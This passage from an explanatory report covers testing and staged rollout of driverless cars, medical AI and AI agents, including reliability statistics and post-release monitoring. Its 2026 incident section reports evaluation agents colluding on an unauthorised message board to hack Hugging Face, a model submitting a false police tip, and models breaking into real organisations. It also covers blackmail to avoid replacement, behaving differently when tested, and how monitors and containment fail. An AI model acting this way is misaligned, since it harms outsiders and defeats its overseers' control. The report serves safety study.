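|---|---|---|---|
| Would not brake | Did not brake | 9,900 | The system was right |
| Would brake | Did not brake | 40 | Braking was not needed to avoid a collision |
| Would brake | Braked | 50 | Unknown whether braking was needed |
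| Would not brake | Braked | 10 | Unknown whether the system missed a danger |

The tester wants to know what share of real dangers the system would have caught. All the dangers are among the 60 decisions in which the driver braked, but the record does not show which of those were dangerous, so the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. The 40 unnecessary alarms are clearer, but the record does not show what effect they would have had, such as whether a car behind would have hit the test car if it had braked suddenly.

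To fill the gap, the tester can take the recording up to the moment of braking and simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad cite research that did this for driverless cars on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have responded. They warn that the result depends on the model. Suppose the simulated pedestrians step back quickly, and the tester finds 20 real dangers among the 50 decisions and 1 among the 10. The system would have caught 20 of 21, or 95%. If the simulated pedestrians keep walking, the same recordings might give 45 and 9, and the system would have caught 45 of 54, or 83%.

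Testers should report both results. They can also check the simulator against decisions in which the driver didn't intervene, because the testers know how those ended. This is only a partial check, since the driver didn't intervene partly because those situations were easy.

Medicine has the same problem. Suppose software recommends a treatment for 200 patients, and doctors who cannot see the recommendations treat 150 of them.

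| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 30 of 120 (25%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Less ill | 0 of 30 (0%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| All | 30 of 150 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Doctors mostly treated the sickest patients, which makes the treatment appear to double the death rate. Among both the severely ill and the less ill, treated patients died at a lower rate than untreated ones. Applying each group's rates to all 130 severely ill and 70 less ill patients, about 16% would die if doctors treated everyone and 27% if they treated nobody. This estimate relies heavily on the ten severely ill patients who went untreated. If doctors didn't treat them because they were already beyond help, the comparison exaggerates the benefit, and only a randomized trial can reliably rule that out.

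Shadow mode is even less informative for an AI agent, because each step depends on the result of the last. If the agent proposes to send an email and nobody sends it, the agent gets no reply to act on. To test beyond the first few steps, the tester needs a replica of the outside world.

### Two evaluations that did harm in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether several models, including an unreleased one, could exploit flaws in practice software. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI, along with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

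OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous logs, and those agents often made mistakes. The investigators also lacked records of a small part of the activity.

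Many of the agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this.

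The other case came to light in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several kinds of unwanted action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, written as if by a witness who had seen someone near the scene. It had been told not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions did not rule out filling in forms.

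The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. The police agreed that their own safeguards had limited the effect, but they called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

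### Containing the next test

Testers should use technical barriers to keep a model inside the test rather than rely on the model to stay there. An instruction not to contact outsiders can be incomplete, as the police tip showed, or the model may ignore it. A network that can reach only approved addresses doesn't depend on the model's judgement. AISI had given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it now requires testers to justify such access each time. Barriers must also separate test runs from one another, because OpenAI's agents achieved together what single agents could not.

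Testers also need to check that the barriers exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run could have exposed the mistake.

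Monitoring has to happen during the test. AISI's agents acted against real people and projects between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring then picked up unusual traffic. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert, but they had no monitoring of the test itself. Reading records afterwards is slower and can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

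OpenAI ran live monitors on much of its other work but not on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, according to Virtualization Review (2026).

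A monitor prevents harm only if an alert leads to action. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Software can do a lot in that time. The July agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or around 290 every half hour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer monitor at Anthropic that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic stopping will sometimes end a harmless run, but the run can usually be repeated without much loss.

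Testers can also reduce the pressure on agents to misbehave by confirming that each task can be solved and giving full credit to a model that correctly reports that it is stuck. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of its October cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to succeed, so making tasks solvable is not enough by itself.

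Outsiders affected by a test need prompt notice because they may not know that anything has happened. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. Hugging Face detected its intruders and announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. A test plan can name the person who will contact those affected and set a deadline, such as 24 hours after discovery. Otherwise staff must decide both during an emergency, when their employer has reasons to delay.

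### What safer tests fail to reveal

Isolation makes a test less realistic. A copied website does not respond like the real one, and a simulated maintainer may accept code that a real one would reject. Removing a product's usual safeguards also changes the result. When OpenAI reran its hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the rate of attacks on infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Testing the bare model is the right way to find out what a thief could do with it, but its failure rate does not describe the finished product.

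A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that recognising the test changed the behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They altered how much models reasoned about being tested and found that more awareness led to less covert misbehaviour.

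The resulting error can be large. If a model recognises a share a of tests, and misbehaves at rate r₁ when it does and r₀ when it does not, the measured rate is

a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

Suppose r₁ is 0.1% and r₀ is 5%. A test that the model recognises 90% of the time gives a measured rate of 0.59%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, its rate in use is 4.8%, about eight times as high. Repeating the same test would not reveal the difference.

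A model can also become more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's July cases, the models were told that they were in a simulation and could attack anything in it. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious program would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. The program ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but the older Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

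Testers can make an isolated test more convincing by building it from recent real tasks and checking how often the model recognises it as a test. Falsely telling a model that a real environment is simulated is a poor way to reassure it, because the model then has one less reason to stop if the isolation fails.

### People who have not agreed to the test

Medical researchers normally need a participant's informed consent. Pedestrians cannot consent to every test car that passes, and the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no chance to refuse. Requiring consent from everyone who might be affected would rule out almost any test in public, and learner drivers are already allowed on public roads without it. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the test adds much to the risks people already face, whether a safer test could answer the same question, and whether someone other than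 the developer has approved it. Those who bear the risk should also know about the test and receive compensation if it harms them.

Since 1996, US rules have allowed some emergency medicine trials on patients who are too ill to consent, if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patient could benefit directly. Researchers must consult the community beforehand and announce the trial publicly. This precedent supports public consultation for road tests, but road tests are harder to justify in one respect, because a pedestrian near a test car gains little from the test, while the car's developer may gain a great deal.

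Refusing a test can still do more harm than running it. Suppose a year of supervised driving in a city would cause an expected 0.05 extra deaths. If the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, the trial would let the city adopt them a year earlier and prevent four deaths. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm if the chance that the cars are safer is above 1.25%. This calculation includes only deaths, and it does not settle whether it is fair to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. The trial also has this benefit only if it would change the city's decision and tests in a simulator or on a closed track could not.

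Cancelling a test for a dangerous ability protects the public only if the developer also holds back the model. If the developer releases it anyway, criminals may be the first to learn what it can do, and nobody will have measured whether its safeguards can stop them.

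## How fast may a deployment grow?

Once tests have shown what they safely can, an operator can learn more only by putting the system to use. A *staged rollout* keeps the early risk small: deployment begins on a small scale and grows only when the evidence from each stage meets conditions set in advance. The rule for one stage of a driverless taxi service might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
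|---|---|
| Limit on exposure | 20 taxis in one district, and no more than 50,000 trips |
| Period | Three months, with at least 10,000 trips after dark |
| Expand to 60 taxis | No crash injures anyone, and the taxis complete the night trips |
| Hold at 20 taxis | No crash injures anyone, but there are too few night trips to judge |
| Retreat to supervised driving | The software causes a crash that injures someone |

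The limit applies to trips as well as cars because every trip is another chance of an accident. If the taxis have an injury crash on 1 trip in 10,000, a stage of 50,000 trips will lead to about five. A stage of 5,000 trips has only a 39% chance of causing any, but that also means a 61% chance that it ends without revealing the problem.

The company should fix the conditions before the stage begins, because by the end it may have bought the next 40 cars and will be tempted to explain a crash away. It should also decide at the planned time, since repeatedly checking live data increases the risk of being misled by chance. The hard part is deciding how much bigger the next stage may be.

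### What a clean record supports

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a way to calculate how fast a deployment may grow. They estimate how likely the system is to get through a stated amount of further operation without an accident, rather than trying to prove that its accident rate is below some tiny figure.

Their assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault, in which case its design will never cause an accident. (Burst tyres and reckless drivers are a separate matter.) Otherwise the system has a fault and causes an accident on each trip with some probability q. After T trips without an accident, the chance of F more is

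R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

Nobody knows q. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a complete set of prior beliefs about it, and with no accidents to learn from, the answer would depend heavily on beliefs that nobody can justify. Bishop and colleagues instead use *conservative Bayesian inference*. They consider every set of prior beliefs about q that is consistent with the few an assessor can defend, and update on the evidence using the set that makes R lowest.

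The lowest R comes from a single value of q. Suppose P is 0.9 and the taxis have made 1,000 trips without an accident.

| If there is a fault, it causes an accident once in | Chance that the next 5,000 trips are free of accidents |
|---|---|
| 100,000 trips | 99.5% |
| 10,000 trips | 96.4% |
| 2,700 trips | 94.0% |
| 1,000 trips | 96.1% |
| 333 trips | 99.4% |

The worst case is a moderately dangerous fault, because a very dangerous one would probably have shown up already and a very mild one will probably stay hidden for another 5,000 trips.

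To find it exactly, write s for the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past trips, (1 − q)^T, and k for the ratio F/T. Then

R = [P + (1 − P)s^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)s].

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives R = (k + 1)s^k at the minimum. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, both equations hold at s = 0.69, so R is about 94%. The equations no longer include the number of past trips, so a thousand clean trips support 94% confidence in the next 5,000, and a million support the same confidence in the next five million.

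The assessor had most of that confidence before the trips began. With P at 0.9, the assessor was already 90% sure of no accident over any distance, and the clean trips cut the remaining risk from 10% to 6%. In Littlewood and Strigini's argument, by contrast, an observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance of lasting five times as long again at only one in six.

Judged at the outset, the chance of an accident at any point across all the stages cannot exceed 10%, because all the risk comes from the single possibility that the system has a fault. The 6% therefore does not add up from stage to stage.

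The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which past safe operation supports a required probability of no accident. It is sensitive to that requirement. If a regulator insists on 95% instead of 94%, the horizon falls from five times the past to about three. Bishop and colleagues calculate the P that an assessor needs at the start:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
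|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the prior is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the method is useful only for expanding a deployment by a factor of a few at a time.

### From trips to months

A horizon measured in trips runs out sooner if the fleet is growing. With a fixed fleet, trips accumulate at a steady rate, so the horizon in calendar time is k times the period already operated. If k is 5, two clean months support the next ten months of operation.

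Now suppose a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month. The fleet grows in proportion to time t, so its total operation grows with t². The horizon h ends when total operation reaches k + 1 times its present amount:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 5, that is 1.45 times the past. If the factory works at a constant pace, whether fast or slow, a clean year supports about another 17 months.

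Many technology companies hope to grow exponentially. If total operation is proportional to e^(gt), the same condition gives

e^(g(t+h)) = (k + 1)e^(gt), so h = ln(k + 1)/g.

Time has disappeared from the answer. However long the clean record becomes, the horizon never gets any longer.

| How the fleet grows (k = 5) | Horizon after 1 clean year | After 5 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 5 years | 25 years |
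| Same number of vehicles added each month | 1.45 years | 7.2 years |
| Total operation doubles every year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Total operation doubles every 3 months | 7.8 months | 7.8 months |

This can be used to limit how fast a deployment grows. A city that reviews a taxi company's permit once a year will want the horizon to reach the next review. With k = 5, total operation must then take at least 4.6 months to double.

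A sudden jump in production also shortens the horizon. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a factory has been adding vehicles at a constant rate for five years when an identical second factory opens. If one unit is the operation of one factory's annual output for a year, the fleet has accumulated 5²/2 = 12.5 units. The horizon ends when the total reaches six times that, or 75 units. With one factory, (5 + h)²/2 = 75 gives a horizon h of 7.2 years. With two, (5 + h)²/2 + h²/2 = 75 gives 5.8 years. If production quadruples instead, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes three clean years to return to 7.2.

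The drop is much larger when mass production follows a pilot. Five pilot vehicles that run for two years without an accident have a horizon of ten years if the fleet stays at five. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Bishop and colleagues show that adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

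### Systems that certainly have faults

A simple safety monitor on a mine truck might contain no dangerous faults, but nobody can believe that of a neural network driving through a city. For the network, an assessor can at most defend the belief that the accident rate is probably below some low figure. The method still works for a while with that weaker belief.

Bishop and colleagues imagine an assessor who is 80% confident that a test car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and who wants 90% confidence that each stage will be accident-free. The table gives a k of 3. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

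| Month | Clean vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months supported | Cars used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 onwards | 13 | 39 | 9, for 4.3 months |

The first month has no operating record, so someone must accept it on the 80% prior alone. The calculation also treats a rate of one accident per 100 million kilometres as zero. This is reasonable for the first million kilometres, when the chance of at least one accident at that rate is 1%. Over 100 million kilometres the chance would be 63%, so the assessor needs better evidence about the rate long before then.

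RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits the question by applying conservative Bayesian inference to the death rate. It assumes an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because simple, well-checked safety equipment backs up the neural networks.

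The most pessimistic reading of that belief is a 90% chance that the cars are exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that they are very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in their favour are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A run of n clean miles multiplies the odds by e^((p−ε)n), where p is the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. So

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

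An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior, and 69 million miles is justified only if the assessor can defend starting at 90%. No amount of clean driving would support a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because the assessor's prior gave zero probability to rates that low.

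Assessors also have to repeat the search for the worst case whenever they assess a different quantity. Zhao and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic beliefs about the accident rate are not the most pessimistic ones about, say, the expected number of accidents. Reusing the beliefs from one assessment in the other makes the result too optimistic.

### After an update or a move

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but companies update driving software often and expand into new cities. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, a record of past use counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) object in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this discards useful evidence, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable.

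They suggest that an assessor estimate the probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one. A high estimate can be supported if the new version is the old one with an independent safety monitor added or a known defect removed, or if the new city has fewer of the situations that are hard for the system. None of these guarantees it, because a repair sometimes introduces a new fault. The record of similar repairs is the best guide to how often that happens.

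Even a little doubt is expensive. Suppose the cars have driven the 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim about a second. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more clean miles it needs there:

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same figures apply to a new software version. In the last row, the second city needs 170 million miles, more than the first city needed with no earlier driving to draw on. This is because the assessor had a direct reason to think the cars very safe in the first city, but has only the comparison between the cities to go on for the second. An assessor who can defend the original 90% belief for the second city too would need fewer miles by starting afresh there.

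Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor hold both kinds of belief. Their example is a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive the same streets in spring and summer, when 9% of situations are difficult instead of 14%. The assessor is 80% confident, for each half of the year, that the car fails in no more than 1 situation in 10,000, and 90% confident that it does no worse in summer than in winter. The claim is that the car fails in no more than 1 situation in 1,000 in summer.

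In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The ratio depends on the beliefs chosen, so it is not a general rule. The car's software also stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work.

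An operator should therefore treat a large update much like a new city and give it its own smaller stage. It can run the new version in a tenth of the fleet first, which limits the harm if that version turns out to be worse than the old one.

### Counting after a failure

In the simplest form of the method, a single accident permanently removes all confidence in the system. The accident proves that the system has a fault, and since the assessor has no other belief about q, the worst case is that the system fails nearly every time. This reaction is reasonable early on, because a car that is supposed to have one serious accident in 100 million kilometres should not have one in its first 100,000.

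It is less reasonable for a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe system will have an accident eventually. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that confidence can recover after a failure if the assessor held at least two more beliefs from the start. For example, these could be how likely a faulty system is to fail less than once in a million demands, and how likely it is to fail between once in a million and once in 100,000. A single upper limit is not enough because, in the worst case, a system below the limit almost never fails, so the failure must have come from a very bad one.

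Recovery can still be very slow. With Zhao and colleagues' 90% prior, supporting the claim that driverless cars cause no more than 4.12 deaths per billion miles, under half the human rate, takes about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. Under the worst-case assumption, a safe car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

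Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing the fault and restarting the count of failure-free demands from zero. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that this can be more lenient than keeping the failure on the record. Suppose a tester wants 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands, and begins by treating every failure probability as equally likely. The tester needs 4,602 demands if none fail, but 9,229 in total if one does and stays on the record.

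If the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, restarting the count requires 4,602 more demands without a failure. Keeping the failure in the count, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, requires 8,229 more. Restarting assumes that the fix worked and created no new fault, but fixes sometimes fail, as one by the driverless-taxi company Waymo did.

However, the prior determines which count is stricter. Under one of the conservative priors that Salako and Muhammad examine, the required total is 46,861 demands with no failure or 52,320 with one. If the failure comes on demand 20,000, restarting the count requires 46,861 more demands, while keeping the failure in the count requires only 32,320 more. It is safer to calculate both and use the larger, though neither protects against a fix that makes the system worse.

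### Where does the prior come from?

Everything above depends on a number that somebody has to supply before the rollout begins. Evidence for it can come from the record of similar systems, checks on the code, simulated driving, and proofs about simple safety equipment. Salako and Muhammad, writing about driverless-car monitors, recommend formal interviews in which experts say how surprised they would be by particular successes and failures. Analysts of American nuclear plants have used such methods where data were lacking. The interviews let other people inspect the experts' judgement, but don't guarantee that it is correct.

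Suppose assessors are 90% confident that systems are free of dangerous faults, but only 70% of those systems are. Their 94% confidence in five times the past operation should then be 81%, and the risk is about three times what they thought. Past cases give assessors some reason to be modest. Bishop and colleagues recall that, despite expensive checking, the Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket.

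The same three researchers put the problem in one line of arithmetic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take a system that its makers claim will fail no more than once in a billion demands. Suppose the claim has a 99% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong the system fails up to once in 1,000. The risk on the next demand is then at most

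0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1 in 100,000.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt, so halving the doubt would halve the risk, while improving the claim to one in a trillion would change almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues therefore call for data on how often safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and by how much. Until an industry has such data, it makes sense for someone other than the developer to set the prior before the first stage and to publish how much a lower prior would change the permitted growth.

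### When a long clean run is bad news

The calculations also assume that trips are independent. A hundred and twenty cars driven through one mild June accumulate as many vehicle-months as one car driven for ten years, but they provide no evidence about driving in snow. Cars that run the same program can also all fail at the same time.

Allowing for this possibility has a strange effect, which Salako and Zhao worked out in two papers. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a system fails once in 100,000 demands, which is good enough, and a 5% chance that it fails once in 10,000, which is not. The remaining 5% is the chance that the system fails once in 10,000 demands but the test will show no failures regardless, because the demands are too easy or nobody notices the failures.

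| Clean demands | Confidence that the system is good enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 87% |
| 300,000 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | Below 0.1% |

Even the good system should have failed about ten times in a million demands, so a perfect score is far more likely if something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall in confidence for three starting beliefs, each with a 5% doubt of this kind. When they assumed the tests were independent, confidence kept rising towards certainty.

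Confidence falls partly because the pessimistic reading of the prior treats "no more than once in 100,000" as exactly once in 100,000, which rules out a system that fails less often. The fall does not mean that the system gets worse as it keeps succeeding. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that confidence levels off rather than collapsing if the system might have no faults. With a 70% chance of no faults and a 5% doubt about the test, confidence cannot rise above about 93%, however many clean demands follow.

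Evidence about the test raises the limit on how fast a deployment may grow. A few failures can help, because they show that the demands are not all easy and that someone notices when the system fails. An operator can get much of the same reassurance without waiting for an accident by reproducing known failures to check whether they appear in its records, and by making sure that each stage includes the conditions that the next one will bring.

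### Harms too large for a first accident

A 6% chance of an accident may be tolerable when the accident is a minor collision, but it is not tolerable for a reactor meltdown or the release of a dangerous virus. Requiring a much smaller chance shortens the horizon to almost nothing. If P is 0.9 and the public will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster during the next stage, a full year of accident-free operation would support about 13 more minutes.

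A higher prior doesn't make the method workable. To run such a system for many years at that level of risk, an assessor would need to be about 99.9999% sure from the start that it had no dangerous fault, and the clean record would add almost nothing to that confidence. Staged growth also depends on being able to scale back after an accident. A taxi company can take its cars off the road after one crash and learn from it, but if the first accident is the catastrophe, scaling back comes too late to prevent it.

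A staged rollout can still help with such a system if the early stages make the catastrophe impossible, for instance by keeping the software disconnected from the plant's controls. The record from those stages then provides evidence about ordinary mistakes, but very little about what will happen when the operator connects the controls.

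## What should be watched after release, and when should a system be withdrawn?

A staged rollout limits harm only if somebody notices when the system fails and has the power to stop it. The clearest evidence of failure, such as an injury or a confirmed misdiagnosis, comes after the harm is done. Operators therefore also watch for earlier signals, which are more common but may have little connection to harm.

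| | Driverless taxi | Software that reads chest X-rays | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals | Near misses, hard braking, staff taking control | Radiologists overruling the software, images from a new scanner | Answers flagged by a filter, new kinds of request |
| Late signals | Injuries and deaths | Missed tumours that doctors find months later | Confirmed harm to a user |

The new scanner and the new requests are examples of *drift*, a change in the inputs that a system receives.

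### How well do early signals predict harm?

The evidence is best for driving. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared police crash reports from California and Virginia with hard braking by ordinary drivers, recorded through Google's Android Auto. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did, and roads with more hard braking had more crashes, after allowing for the type of road. But the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the analysis used natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California. The study also did not compare drivers or versions of driving software.

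Near misses have the same limitation. Cars often come within 1.5 seconds of a collision without crashing. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity, but not for calculating how many crashes to expect.

An early signal can improve while a system gets worse. For example, a car that stops detecting pedestrians will brake hard less often. Hospitals face a similar problem when they track how often radiologists override software. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing the software's result with the radiologist's final report as a substitute for measuring accuracy. Suppose the software misses ten tumours a month and radiologists catch eight of them. If they come to trust the software and catch only four, overrides halve even though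 missed tumours rise from two to six.

Drift is an even weaker signal. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their statistical test detected the change in the images, but the software's overall accuracy in recognising 14 conditions barely changed. The test also needed a lot of data. With 500 images it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it did so only when the increase reached 40%. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

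Inputs can drift without causing errors, so drift is a reason to retest a system on recent cases but by itself a poor reason to withdraw it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that most research on medical AI detects such shifts without assessing their effect on performance. A faulty software update can also cause errors when the inputs have not changed.

### Reviewing a sample of live use

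Suppose a chatbot has a million interactions a day, 1 in 100,000 is harmful (ten a day), and an automatic filter catches 80% of the harmful ones. People could review a random 0.1% of interactions or those the filter flags.

| Method | Reviews a day | Harmful interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Random 0.1% | 1,000 | One every 100 days |
| Filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions | About 1,000 | Eight a day |
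| Filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless interactions | About 50,000 | Eight a day |

The last row is close to what a real filter can do. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports that its filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests in tests when allowed to flag 5% of safe ones. At 30 seconds each, 50,000 reviews would take about 52 people a full working day.

A second model can check the flags first. In one test on real conversations, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found that 66% of a simple classifier's flags were correct, compared with 97% when a language model had to confirm each one. The researchers could not estimate how many cases their system missed because they had no representative sample of all responses.

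Random review is needed because people who read only flagged interactions will never see the harmful ones the filter misses, which number two a day in the example. If reviewers also read 1,000 random unflagged interactions a day, they read one in 999, so each harmful one they find must count as about 999. Most likely they will find none in 100 days. By the zero-failure bound, 100,000 clean reviews would still be consistent with up to 30 missed cases a day. The operator therefore could not rule out that the filter catches as few as 8 in 38 harmful interactions, or 21%.

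Reviewers can find more of the missed cases by using the filter's scores. Suppose half of these cases are among the 10,000 interactions that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If reviewers spend 500 of their 1,000 daily reviews on this group, they will find one of its missed cases every 20 days instead of every 1,000 days, and each will count as 20 in the estimate of the total. The other 500 reviews should stay random, because some harmful interactions will have very low scores.

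Pinterest has sampled posts every day for over a year to measure how often its users see harmful ones. Dobi and colleagues report that choosing posts by risk score as well as number of views put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample. Every post has some chance of being selected, even if it has no score yet. In a simulation, giving the scores moderate weight made the estimate about twice as precise as ignoring them, but giving them too much weight made it less precise than ignoring them.

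In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used both methods to check Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A language model searched 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's safety filter had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 were real cases. In 77 of the 80, Ash had directed the user to crisis support anyway. One user had described self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which did not trigger the filter.

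Clinicians then read 600 random conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six that involved a risk, and the chatbot had offered crisis support in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that it fails to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved a risk, and for those, six successes out of six rule out only failure rates above 39%. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

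### Why daily checks raise false alarms

If an operator runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on new data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Some common tests raise false alarms much more often. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no real change in the data. A widely used drift index gave an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on fewer than two when there were 200.

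Sequential methods allow for repeated checks. One of the simplest is the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s. To detect a fall in performance, the operator updates a running total S after each result x:

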